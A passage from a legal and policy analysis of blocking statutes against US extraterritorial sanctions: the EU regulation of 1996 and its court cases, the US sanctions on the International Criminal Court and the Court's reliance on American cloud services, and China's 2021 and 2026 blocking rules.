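The court in The Hague could rule on Sensor's refusal only because a customer had sued. If a subsidiary obeys an American embargo and its customer buys elsewhere instead of suing, a host state that relies on contract law can do nothing. In November 1996 the European Union adopted Regulation 2271/96, known as the EU blocking statute, which forbids people and companies in Europe from complying with certain American sanctions, whether or not a customer complains.

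### The American laws of 1996

In 1996 Congress passed two laws that threatened foreign companies, including those with no American owner. President Clinton signed the Helms-Burton Act in March, after Cuba shot down two planes flown by Cuban exiles. Its Title III lets Americans sue any company that "traffics" in property the Cuban government took from them. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2021), a company traffics if it owns the property, occupies the land or profits from either. A Florida court could therefore order a Spanish hotel chain to pay a multiple of the loss for running a hotel on confiscated land in Havana. Title IV lets the State Department bar executives of companies that traffic in such property, and their families, from the United States.

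The Iran and Libya Sanctions Act followed in August and penalized large investments in either country's oil and gas industry. In 1982 the United States had justified its orders by citing a company's American parent or its use of an American design. The act applied even to a French oil company drilling in Iran with its own money and equipment. Such a company risked losing loans, government contracts and export licenses in the United States.

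In the preamble to *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), the Council of the EU called the circumstances exceptional and said that such laws harmed the Community's interests and legal order.

### The regulation and its annex

Under Article 11, the Council of the EU's regulation applies to every company incorporated in the EU, EU nationals who live there, most other residents, and anyone else acting in a professional capacity on EU territory. It makes no exception for foreign-owned companies, so a German subsidiary of an American parent has the same duties as its German competitors. The regulation does not cover an American company's branch in Frankfurt, but it covers the people who work there.

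The annex lists the American laws that the regulation blocks, which in 1996 were the Cuban Democracy Act, the Helms-Burton Act, the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act and the Treasury's Cuban regulations. Because the Cuban regulations contain the "owned or controlled" test, the Treasury forbids a French subsidiary of a Texas company to trade with Cuba, while the EU forbids it to refuse such trade because of the Treasury's ban.

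A European company may obey any American measure that does not rest on a law listed in the statute's annex. The annex includes the Treasury's Iran regulations but not the 1977 emergency act itself. The European Commission can add a law to the annex unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within two months. Either body can extend that period by four months. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the Commission to use this power against the US sanctions on the International Criminal Court.

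The main prohibition, in Article 5, bars anyone covered by the regulation from complying with a listed law, or with any demand based on it, "actively or by deliberate omission", whether directly or through a subsidiary or intermediary. The Commission may exempt a company if disobeying the US law would seriously damage the company's interests or those of the EU.

Under Article 2, if a listed law affects a company's interests, its directors and managers must tell the Commission within 30 days. This duty is broader than the one in Canada's 1992 order, which applies when someone with influence over the company sends it an instruction. A European company must report even if its bank has only delayed a payment from Cuba.

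Article 4 bars European courts and authorities from recognizing or enforcing foreign judgments based on a listed law. An American who wins a Helms-Burton case against a Spanish hotel chain therefore cannot collect from the chain's property in Spain, but can still collect from its property in the United States. Article 6, like the later Canadian provision, lets the chain recover its losses and legal costs from whoever caused them, if necessary out of that person's assets in the EU. Bringing a Helms-Burton claim is therefore riskier for an American corporation with a large European subsidiary than for a Miami family with no property in Europe.

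Article 9 lets each member state set its own penalties, provided they are effective, proportional and dissuasive. The same act can therefore carry different penalties in Austria and Germany, and enforcement depends on national officials who may have little interest in a dispute with the United States.

### The settlement of 1997 and 1998

The EU had also brought a case against the Helms-Burton Act at the World Trade Organization. In April 1997 the two sides reached an understanding. The EU suspended its case, and the Clinton administration agreed to keep suspending the right to sue under Title III and to ask Congress for authority to waive Title IV's visa bans.

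They completed the bargain at a summit in London on May 18, 1998. The European governments agreed to discourage investment in illegally expropriated property, for example by denying it official loans and insurance. On the same day, Washington waived sanctions against the French company Total and its Russian and Malaysian partners, which had agreed to invest $2 billion in Iran's South Pars gas field. Congress never gave the president the power to waive the visa bans, so the European promises on investment did not take effect. Successive presidents nevertheless suspended Title III every six months for more than two decades.

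This is the best evidence that the blocking statute gives Europe bargaining power, but not very strong evidence. Clinton had first suspended the lawsuits in July 1996, four months before the EU adopted the regulation. The case at the World Trade Organization probably worried Washington more, because a ruling on whether the embargo fell under the national security exception could have damaged the organization whichever side won. The statute may have helped by making American companies with property in Europe less willing to sue.

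The settlement did not change American law either. On May 2, 2019, the Trump administration fully reactivated Title III, although the EU could still retaliate under Article 6.

### BAWAG, 2007

The statute's clearest test involving an American owner came in Austria. In April 2007 the American investment firm Cerberus was buying BAWAG, the country's fifth-largest bank. Before the sale closed, BAWAG told about 100 Cuban customers that it had to cancel their accounts because US sanctions barred Cerberus from buying a bank that kept them, according to Reuters' *Austria charges bank after Cuban accounts cancelled*.

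The bank had openly given American law as its reason, so the breach was unusually easy to prove. Ursula Plassnik, the foreign minister, told parliament that BAWAG had violated the EU rules and that she had started proceedings against it. The Export Law Blog put the possible fine at €73,000, or about €730 for each customer. That could hardly have deterred a large bank in the middle of a sale, which was probably more worried by a foreign minister's public accusation.

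Austria did not impose the fine. The foreign ministry ended the proceedings on June 21, 2007, because the bank had unblocked the accounts, according to *BAWAG Process June 2008* (2014), a blog that cites a ministry press release. The blog is a weak source, but the outcome it describes is plausible and resembles that of the Wal-Mart dispute in Canada ten years earlier.

The blog does not explain how Cerberus reconciled the reopened accounts with American law. A US license is the most likely explanation, since its lawyers had treated the accounts as an obstacle to the purchase. If so, Austria's pressure worked partly because the US government was willing to make an exception for 100 bank accounts.

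### The withdrawal from Iran in 2018

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement that had lifted sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear program. The Commission responded by adding the renewed American sanctions to the annex, effective August 7, the day the first of them returned. One of the added laws, the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act, created the "owned or controlled" rule for Iran. Most of the others expose companies with no American owner to secondary sanctions.

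Large European companies left Iran anyway:

| Company | Business in Iran | Decision in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Total, France | Half of a project to develop part of South Pars, worth up to $4.8 billion | Withdrew by August |
| PSA, France, maker of Peugeot and Citroën cars | Joint ventures; sales of 444,600 vehicles in 2017 | Began suspending its ventures in June |
| Daimler, Germany | Plans to build trucks with Iranian partners | Halted its activities in August |
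| Maersk, Denmark | Shipping | Began winding down in May |
| SWIFT, Belgium, which carries messages between banks | Links to Iranian banks | Suspended some of those banks in November |

Total had explained in May that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing operations. Without a waiver from Washington, it could not risk losing them for one gas field. PSA also left, although it did not sell cars in the United States at the time; a company without American customers can still depend on American banks, investors and suppliers.

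Trade between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. Imports from Iran, which were mostly oil, fell by more than 90 percent. Iran's recession explains some of the fall in European exports, but it does not explain why European refiners stopped buying Iranian oil. In 2019, France, Germany and Britain set up a company, INSTEX, to settle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

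The statute could not have prevented most of this, because it lets a company leave a market for commercial reasons, such as losing access to American banks. In October 2018 a Hamburg court accepted this argument from a bank that had dropped an international logistics company as a customer. According to the Commission's report, the court held that the statute did not oblige European companies to continue business with Iranian entities against their commercial interests.

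American pressure has since increased. In August 2026 Washington warned companies worldwide that they could lose access to the dollar system if they kept trading with Iran, according to Euronews' *What the new US sanctions on Iran mean for European businesses* (2026). The EU is also less opposed to American policy than it was in 2018. Euronews' *US claims EU joined new Iran sanctions push* (2026) reports that the EU endorsed the new campaign but did not join it, contrary to the US Treasury secretary's announcement.

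### *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland*

The EU's highest court first interpreted the statute 25 years after its adoption, in a case between Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank, and Telekom Deutschland, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom. The bank's Hamburg branch bought its telephone and internet services from Telekom. The United States put the bank back on the SDN list in November 2018. Telekom terminated its contracts with the bank less than two weeks after the renewed sanctions took effect, according to Plesner's *First ruling on the EU Blocking Statute against US secondary sanctions* (2021).

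A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to restore the service until the contracts expired, because the bank had always paid and could go on paying. Telekom then used its ordinary right to end the contracts with notice and without giving a reason. The bank objected that the real reason was the American list, and the appeal court in Hamburg referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the EU.

On December 21, 2021, the Court held that Article 5 applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything. A narrower reading would have made the article almost useless, because cautious companies obey American rules without waiting for an order.

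The Court also held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons if the law governing the contract allows this. But if the evidence initially suggests that the company was complying with a listed law, it must prove that it had another reason. This helps customers, who normally cannot see a supplier's internal discussions. Bank Melli could point to the dates, which Telekom then had to explain.

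In an opinion delivered in May, Advocate General Hogan, who advised the Court, had gone further and proposed that a company should always have to justify ending a contract with a listed Iranian customer. Steptoe's *First Court of Justice judgment to interpret EU Blocking Statute* describes the judgment as more nuanced than his opinion. The Court's rule leaves companies more freedom, but it also makes it easier for a company to hide its motive by waiting a few months and writing nothing down.

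Finally, the Court said that if Telekom had broken Article 5, a German court could annul the termination unless this would affect Telekom disproportionately. The judges had to weigh the statute's aims against the likelihood and size of Telekom's losses if it kept its customer. Telekom earned about half its sales in the United States, so those losses could be very large. But Agence Europe's *EU blocking statute can be invoked in civil proceedings* notes that Telekom had not applied for an exemption, and the Court said the German judges should take this into account.

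Because the Court requires proportionality, a company's case for ignoring the European ban gets stronger as Washington's threats get more severe. The statute may therefore protect customers least when American pressure is greatest. Enforcing the ban regardless of the harm to the company would also be hard to defend, since it could ruin the company over a dispute between two governments. The Court's approach is reasonable if companies can get an exemption in time, but Clearstream, a German securities depository, later had to wait more than two years for one.

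Bank Melli won in the end. The Hamburg appeal court annulled the terminations in October 2022, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Telekom's challenge in 2023, according to On Line Opinion's *One case in thirty years* (2026). The litigation took more than four years, and a state-owned bank could afford such a long lawsuit better than most customers could.

### Other customers who went to court

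The Commission's report describes a Dutch case in which the defendant, like Sensor, had an American owner. Exact, a Dutch software company, supplied PAM, a distributor in Curaçao that sold the software to companies in Cuba. An American investment company bought Exact, which then ended its agreement with PAM. In June 2019 a Dutch court ordered Exact to continue its services and said that Exact might have breached the blocking statute. With the statute in force, a judge no longer has to decide whether the United States has jurisdiction, which the court in the Sensor case had to do.

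Other national courts reached different results. An Italian court stopped a bank from closing the account of a company with Iranian partners, and another made a bank release an Iranian customer's payment. A French court held that a bank should have given notice before closing an exporter's account, but accepted the risk of American sanctions as a legitimate reason for closing it.

Recent rulings have been more favorable to customers. In June 2025 an appeal court in Frankfurt awarded compensation to a German of Iranian descent whose bank of more than three decades had closed his accounts soon after the United States sanctioned him in 2020. Tehran Bureau's *German court rebukes bank over U.S. sanctions compliance* reports that the judges inferred a breach of Article 5 from the timing, as the Bank Melli judgment allows. In 2026 the Court of Justice held that a US sanctions listing alone does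 not justify refusing someone a bank account, according to Skadden's *An OFAC Listing Alone Does Not Justify Refusing a Bank Account* (2026).

The right to damages under Article 6 has been less useful. A Tehran bank with a branch in Munich had bought securities worth about €10.5 million. Clearstream moved them to a blocked account in August 2019 and in January 2020 refused to carry out a sale. In March 2025 the Federal Court of Justice held that the bank could not claim under Article 6, because its German branch was not a company incorporated in the EU. Bank Melli's branch could rely on the ban in Article 5 because that ban bound Telekom regardless of who its customer was.

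The Munich branch may still succeed under ordinary German property law. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The EU Blocking Statute in light of the German Federal Court* explains that the judges treated the freeze as an interference with the bank's property. They accepted that a serious American threat could in principle excuse it, but the secondary sanctions did not take effect until October 2020, nine months after the attempted sale. The judges sent the case back to the Frankfurt court to decide whether Clearstream was at fault and had caused the loss.

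### How exemptions work

Clearstream is Germany's only licensed central securities depository, so its customers cannot easily switch to a competitor. It has obtained several exemptions from the blocking statute, and two groups of them have led to rulings by the General Court, the EU's second-highest court.

IFIC, a German company that the Iranian state indirectly owns, held shares in German businesses. After the United States put IFIC on its sanctions list in November 2018, Clearstream stopped passing on IFIC's dividends. In April 2020 the Commission authorized Clearstream to comply with the American laws for 12 months, and it renewed the permission in 2021 and 2022. IFIC asked the General Court to annul the decisions.

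The court dismissed the action in July 2023. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-8/21* (2023) explains that the Commission need consider only the interests of the applicant and the EU. The Commission does not have to weigh the harm to the customer, look for a less damaging alternative, hear the customer or publish the decision. The court justified the secrecy by reasoning that if American officials learned that a company had asked for an exemption, they might conclude that it would disobey them without one, and investigate it.

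That reasoning protects the applicant but disadvantages the customer. IFIC lost the use of its dividends through a procedure in which it had no right to be heard. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether exemptions are rare or a routine way around the ban.

The second ruling made exemptions more generous by letting the Commission backdate them. It concerned Middle East Bank, whose Munich branch was in a dispute with Clearstream over a sale the branch had ordered in January 2020. The Commission granted exemptions in April 2023 and June 2024 and backdated both, the first to February 2021, when Clearstream had applied. It said policy reasons unrelated to Clearstream had delayed its decision. The General Court upheld the backdating in December 2025, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *General Court of the EU Issues Blocking Statute Decision* (2025). An EU decision may exceptionally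 take effect before the authorities announce it if its purpose requires this and it respects people's legitimate expectations.

The Commission tells applicants in its published guidance to obey the ban while they wait. After this ruling, a company might reasonably risk obeying American law at once and obtaining permission later. The court limited the exemptions to what American law requires, so Clearstream cannot use its exemption to refuse a humanitarian payment that American law allows.

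A slow answer from the Commission can sometimes help a European company sued in the United States, because the claimant cannot proceed for as long as the American judge is willing to wait. American judges paused two Helms-Burton cases while the defendants sought the Commission's permission to take part. By September 2021 the Spanish hotel company Iberostar had been waiting 528 days for a decision, according to *European Commission (EC) Reports "Several" EU-Based "Persons and Companies" With Libertad Act*.

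### Symbol or protection?

Critics who call the statute symbolic can point to its weak enforcement. Germany caps the fine for breaking Article 5 at €500,000 and does not fine companies that fail to report under Article 2. Banks have far more reason to worry about American penalties. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion to settle American charges over Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

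So far as the public record shows, German authorities have not imposed even the small fine. They opened one case between 2009 and March 2015, which they later dropped, and in January 2019 the economics ministry said that they had never punished a breach. These figures come from the *On Line Opinion* article, whose author campaigns against the Cuba sanctions and had a fundraising appeal frozen by GoFundMe, but the article takes them from the government's answers to parliament. No official figures cover the years since.

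Few companies report their problems to the Commission either. It received 63 notifications from the whole EU between August 2018 and March 2021, 35 about Cuba and 28 about Iran. Eighteen concerned banking, including closed accounts and blocked transfers. The Commission thought many more companies were probably avoiding lawful business out of fear. A company that has decided to obey the US sanctions has little reason to report itself, and the customers it turns away may never learn why.

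The European Commission consulted the public on reforming the statute in the autumn of 2021 (*Summary of Results of the Open Public Consultation*, 2021) but has not proposed a new law. This supports the critics, since the Commission knew about the weaknesses and had a chance to correct them.

Still, the statute has had practical effects. Bank Melli kept its telephone lines, PAM kept its software supplier, and the customer in Frankfurt won compensation. In each case a contract already existed, the customer was willing to sue, and a European company could perform its side without much help from Americans. Total's gas project would have needed banks, insurers and suppliers to risk US penalties for years, and a ban on complying with US sanctions could not make them do that.

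The evidence that the statute gives Europe bargaining power is weaker. Title III stayed suspended while presidents preferred good relations with Europe, but the statute did not stop a president with other priorities from reactivating it. It did not secure exemptions for Total or PSA in 2018 either. It might give Europe more influence if American companies expected to lose property under Article 6, but European claimants would have to win such cases and collect the money.

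An American-owned subsidiary that pleads foreign sovereign compulsion in the United States also has a weaker defense under the statute than under a requisition like the one France imposed on Dresser France. Article 5 forbids the subsidiary to refuse a sale because of American law, but does not require it to sell. American prosecutors can reply that the company could have declined for another reason, and that it had little to fear because European governments almost never impose fines.

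## US sanctions on the International Criminal Court and American digital services in Europe

As of December 2026, the EU has not added the American sanctions on the International Criminal Court to the blocking statute's annex. The Court, in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It has 125 member states, not including the United States. The Court has bought much of its computing from American companies as a continuing service. A software company can close an account at any time, unlike a manufacturer, which cannot take back a compressor it has shipped.

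### From the prosecutor to the whole Court

In November 2024 the Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. President Trump responded on February 6, 2025 with Executive Order 14203, a sanctions order under the 1977 emergency act. It lets the US government freeze the American assets of people who take part in or assist the Court's investigations of Americans or of allies such as Israel. Americans may not provide services to anyone sanctioned under the order. The first person sanctioned was Karim Khan, the Court's prosecutor.

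In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court, and that it had been in contact with the Court since February, throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. By both accounts, the US sanctions led to Khan losing his email within about three months. It is unclear whether Microsoft decided this alone or the Court agreed to remove one user, perhaps to protect everyone else's access.

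Washington sanctioned four judges in June 2025, two more judges and both deputy prosecutors in August, and another two judges in December. By late September 2026 it had listed nine of the Court's 18 judges and four other officials, according to *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* (Duval, 2026). The State Department's figure of 17, cited in *October 9, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026), probably also counts people and groups outside the Court.

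Companies had about a month to end their dealings with a newly listed judge. OFAC (2025), the Treasury's sanctions office, gave them until July 8 for the judges it listed on June 5, 2025, and until January 17, 2026, for those it listed on December 18. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the list, told *Le Monde* that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

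The Court began to replace its American software, and by September 2026 it had switched from Microsoft's programs to openDesk, a German office suite, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), a news agency report based on the *Financial Times*. Because openDesk is open-source, the Court can run its own copy, which no supplier can switch off from abroad. Nazhat Shameem Khan, a deputy prosecutor herself under sanctions, described the preparations as a buffer. The Court had also made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance and paid its staff months in advance.

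The Court's evidence is harder to move to a new supplier than its email. In 2022 the Court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company that works with Microsoft, for cloud software that lets prosecutors store and analyze evidence. If prosecutors still use it, the new office suite removed only part of the Court's dependence on American suppliers.

ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, refused contracts with the Court because it feared US sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). CNews is a Russian trade website reporting at second hand, so the details are uncertain. If the account is right, choosing a supplier without an American owner was not enough to free the Court from American pressure.

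### The listing of October 9, 2026 and its licenses

On October 9, 2026 the US government put the Court itself on the SDN list. The same day it issued four general licenses, which OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) numbers 13 to 16. The law firm Steptoe summarizes them in Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026):

- **License 13** allows transactions needed to maintain or wind down the Court's operations and contracts, including member states' contributions, salaries, insurance and utilities. It expires on April 7, 2027.
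- **License 14** allows telecommunications, internet communications, cloud services and support for enterprise software.
- **License 15** allows pension payments.
- **License 16** allows certain transactions related to the Court's detainees.

License 14 has no fixed end date, according to the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, as relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is a weak source, but its report is consistent with Steptoe's summary, which gives an end date for License 13 and none for License 14. The State Department told *de Volkskrant* that sanctions often include exemptions that serve American economic and security interests.

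American software companies may therefore keep serving the Court after April, while its ordinary payments lose their protection. The banks are the more urgent problem. Atlantic Council's *Could the EU 'blocking statute' protect the ICC from US sanctions?* (2025) had warned 20 months earlier that Dutch banks might suspend their services to the Court. In November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called finding a way to keep international payments flowing "challenging", according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026).

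The listing took effect on October 9, but European leaders spoke as though the sanctions had not yet begun. The EU noted an American decision to delay their entry into force, according to The Brussels Times' *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system* (2026). Pala (2026) reported in *Dutch premier vows to 'do whatever is needed' to defend ICC* that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, told suppliers they could continue for at least six months. The leaders may be right in practice, but the licenses are exceptions to the listing, and the Treasury can normally withdraw a general license before it expires. Neither the banks nor the software companies therefore have a guarantee that the licenses will last their full term.

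### The campaign to extend the annex

The European Commission could add Executive Order 14203 to the blocking statute's annex, which would bar European companies from refusing to serve the Court because of the order. The Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq proposed this in *Defending Justice* in April 2025, five months before the United States sanctioned the group under the same order. Members of the European Parliament put written questions to the Commission. Slovenia called for the statute's use in June 2025, the month the United States sanctioned the Slovenian judge Beti Hohler and three other judges, and Belgium supported the call. In May 2026 Spain asked the Commission to act.

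The Netherlands, which has the most at stake as the Court's host state, was more cautious. In September 2026 Berendsen called the statute a last resort, according to The Hague Insider's *EU blocking statute may be used to shield ICC from Trump sanctions* (2026). A week later the Dutch parliament agreed that the Court needed protection but was divided over using the statute immediately, The Hague Insider reported in *Dutch parliament united on protecting ICC against US sanctions* (2026).

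The listing of the whole Court increased the pressure on the Commission. The chairs of five European Parliament bodies urged it to activate the statute, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament condemns US sanctions on International Criminal Court* (2026). The Court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, complained that companies and campaign groups did not know whether to obey the American sanctions or what they risked by disobeying. He hoped nobody would use talks with Washington as a reason to delay protecting the Court, according to Anadolu's *UCM'den AB'ye ABD yaptırımlarına karşı "bir an önce" harekete geçme çağrısı*.

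The Commission has not committed to using the blocking statute. On October 14 a spokesperson said it was considering every option but was not ready to use the statute. On October 19 it said it had discussed the idea with member states but had set no date. On November 9 Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the statute a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026).

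The latest statement came on December 4 from Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice. He gave no clear answer when asked whether the EU was ready to use the statute, according to Anadolu's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. He said diplomacy still had a chance and that the EU would take any measure necessary to protect the Court's work. He also pointed to a recent notice meant to help European companies keep supplying the Court. Such a notice can reassure companies, but it would not normally forbid them to comply with US sanctions.

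Europe has a reasonable case for waiting. Until April, the licenses let suppliers serve the Court without breaking American rules, so a European ban would add little for them and might provoke Washington into withdrawing the licenses. But a supplier deciding whether to sign a two-year contract has to consider what happens after the license expires. The sanctions also discourage people who sell the Court nothing. The Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026), from a network of more than 2,500 civil society groups, warns that organizations may stop giving the Court evidence or representing victims for fear of American retaliation.

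The procedure also limits how long the Commission can wait. Duval calls it a fast track because neither the Parliament nor the Council of member states has to vote in favor, but both still have two months to object. If the Commission adopts an addition after early February 2027, it will probably not yet bind European companies when License 13 expires, unless both bodies declare early that they will not object. If either used its right to extend the objection period by four months, even an addition adopted in early December would not take effect until June, which strengthens Reboul's case for acting promptly.

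### Why a ban on compliance may not keep a service running

Suppose the Commission adds Executive Order 14203 to the blocking statute's annex, and the Court still buys its email from Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, which sells to many European customers. The order has no "owned or controlled" clause. It binds companies formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and people in the United States, so American ownership alone does not bring the Irish subsidiary under it. The blocking statute would forbid the subsidiary from closing the Court's accounts to comply with the order.

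But the order binds the parent in Washington State and its American engineers. If they can disable an account from the United States, they do not need the Irish subsidiary's help. Article 5 forbids a "deliberate omission" as well as an act, but a subsidiary's failure to restore an account is hardly deliberate if it lacks the technical means to do so.

A European judge could order the subsidiary to restore the service and impose a penalty for every day it failed to do so. This would work only if the local staff had the access and software they needed. Otherwise, the subsidiary would pay the penalty and the Court would still have no email. France had the same problem in 1982, when Dresser France's design data was on an American computer. Telekom Deutschland, by contrast, could obey the Hamburg court and reconnect Bank Melli because it ran the network itself.

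The judge could still put pressure on the parent. The Court could claim damages under Article 6, and Microsoft could lose its large data centers in the EU. That might persuade Microsoft to fight the American order harder or to seek a license. But Microsoft would have to weigh that claim against criminal penalties in the United States, and the Court would receive compensation only long after it had lost its service.

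The statute would be more useful against a refusal by a company such as ProcoliX, which could presumably provide secure email without an American parent's permission. Duval makes a similar argument about the Court's catering or electricity suppliers, which have far less to lose in the United States than a bank that trades with Iran. A European ban might therefore be enough to change their decision.

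But his example has a legal problem. Article 1 of the regulation protects people engaged in international trade, capital movements and related business between the EU and other countries. A bank that receives Japan's contribution to the Court fits that description, but a Dutch caterer serving lunch in The Hague may not, so the companies most able to resist Washington may have the weakest claim to the regulation's protection.

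### What Microsoft has promised

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced several commitments to Europe on April 30, 2025, two weeks before the report about Khan's email. He said Microsoft would promptly contest any government order to suspend or stop its cloud operations in Europe, using every legal means, including going to court. Microsoft promised to write this into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, and to make it binding on the parent and all its subsidiaries. It also said that a board of European nationals only would oversee its European data centers.

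Microsoft's main promise is to contest an order, which does not oblige it to disobey one. If an American court refuses to suspend the order during the case, Microsoft would have to stop the service while it litigated. The promise may therefore give customers little protection, as when Dresser sued in 1982 and the American penalty stayed in force throughout the case.

The wording clearly covers an order to shut down Microsoft's European cloud. It fits sanctions on a customer less well, because they forbid all Americans to deal with that customer and need not include any order to Microsoft. The company could argue that closing Khan's account did not break the commitment, since its cloud operations in Europe continued. The Court probably could not enforce the new contract clause either, because it is neither a national government nor the European Commission. A Spanish ministry would be in a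 stronger position if its contract included the clause.

Microsoft also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court required it to suspend services. This plan is more valuable than the promise to litigate because it could keep a service running even if Microsoft lost in court. The partners would still need trained staff, working data centers and control of customers' accounts and encryption keys, and they would have to manage without new security updates from the United States. The US government might also try to use export controls to stop them from using the code. Without a public test, it is hard to know how quickly a partner could take over.

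A dispute in India gives some idea of what a local court might achieve. Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds about 49 percent, came under EU sanctions in July 2025. Microsoft cut off its email and other services within days. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licenses and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services on July 30, and the case ended before the judges had ruled on whether it had to. The lawsuit and the attention it attracted may have hastened the company's decision, but the case did not test whether the court could force Microsoft to reconnect a customer. Microsoft was also free to restore the services because the US government had not ordered the cut-off. The International Criminal Court could not count on Microsoft having that freedom if Washington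 withdrew License 14.

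## China: the blocking order of 2026 and the division of Nexperia

On May 2, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce forbade companies in China to comply with American sanctions on five oil refineries. Washington had sanctioned the largest of these refineries eight days earlier. The ministry had held the power to issue such an order for five years but had never used it. China is also a party to the dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. A Dutch court took control of Nexperia from that owner, and Nexperia then lost control of its factories in China.

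### The rules of 2021 and 2026

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued the *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures*, known as the Blocking Rules, on January 9, 2021. They apply when a foreign law improperly stops Chinese people or companies from doing normal business with a third country. American sanctions on a Chinese refinery for buying Iranian oil fit this description because Iran is the third country, but an American ban on direct sales from the United States to China does not.

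Chinese companies must report such a measure within 30 days. A group of government departments led by the commerce ministry then considers whether the measure violates international law and how it affects China's sovereignty, security and companies. If the group decides to block it, the ministry issues a prohibition order, which forbids people to recognize, enforce or comply with the foreign measure.

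The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed in June 2021. It covers foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or organizations, even when no third country is involved. The government can retaliate by freezing assets, refusing visas and banning transactions. Article 12 forbids any organization or individual to carry out the foreign measures and lets the injured Chinese party sue. The ministry does not have to issue an order first.

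In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published two broader regulations. Order 834 lets officials investigate foreign threats to Chinese supply chains and restricts the collection of information about those chains inside China. Order 835 covers foreign claims of jurisdiction in general. According to the law firm Reed Smith, officials must consider, among other things, whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection with the conduct it wants to regulate. This test resembles the "genuine connection" of the American *Restatement*, although the Chinese text leaves the government wide discretion.

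Once officials identify a measure as improper under Order 835, they can put foreigners who promote it or help carry it out on a Malicious Entity List. They can freeze a listed company's property in China, stop it from trading or investing there, and extend the penalties to companies it controls. They can also send a prohibition order to a company or person. Anyone who violates the prohibition order may lose access to government contracts, foreign trade or cross-border data transfers, and may be unable to leave China.

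The Ministry of Justice first used Order 835 on May 15, 2026, against a European Union investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a Chinese manufacturer of security scanners. On August 19 the ministry blocked a similar investigation into a Chinese e-commerce company that wanted to buy a German electronics retailer, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*. China has used its new powers against ordinary economic regulation as well as sanctions.

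### The refinery order

The five companies are private refineries that the United States accuses of buying Iranian oil. Traders call such refineries "teapots" because many are small, but Hengli Petrochemical (Dalian) is one of China's largest private refiners. The US Treasury put the five on the SDN list between March 2025 and April 2026, adding Hengli last. According to Trivium China's *China invokes Blocking Rules for first time to combat US sanctions* (2026), Hengli's listing was apparently what finally led Beijing to respond, because sanctions on a refiner of that size could disrupt the whole petrochemical supply chain.

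The ministry's order is short and gives no instructions on how companies should apply it. In the detailed reading that the Chinese law firm Han Kun gives in *从制度到实践* (2026), a company in China may not refuse to trade with one of the five refineries, hold up its payments or end its contracts because of the American listing. It may still do so for a real commercial reason, such as doubts about whether the refinery can pay. The order covers only these five companies, so it does not protect a sixth refinery that Washington sanctions under the same executive orders.

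The order binds an American company's subsidiary in Shanghai because the subsidiary is incorporated in China and is therefore a Chinese legal person. The Dutch court used the same test of nationality in the Sensor case. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the subsidiary must obey the order even if its parent's worldwide sanctions policy requires the opposite.

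Lawyers disagree about whether the order binds foreigners who work for such a subsidiary. Debevoise says it binds foreign nationals in China. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* excludes them, so an American executive, for example, would not have to comply although the subsidiary would. The second reading fits the rules better, since their penalties apply to Chinese citizens and organizations. It would also spare American managers a direct conflict between the order and US sanctions, which bind them wherever they live. They could leave decisions about Hengli to Chinese colleagues.

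A company that cannot obey the order may ask the ministry for an exemption, stating its reasons and the scope it wants. The ministry has 30 days to decide after it accepts the application, and should act faster in urgent cases. Clearstream, by comparison, waited two years or more for the European Commission. Nobody outside the ministry knows which reasons it will accept.

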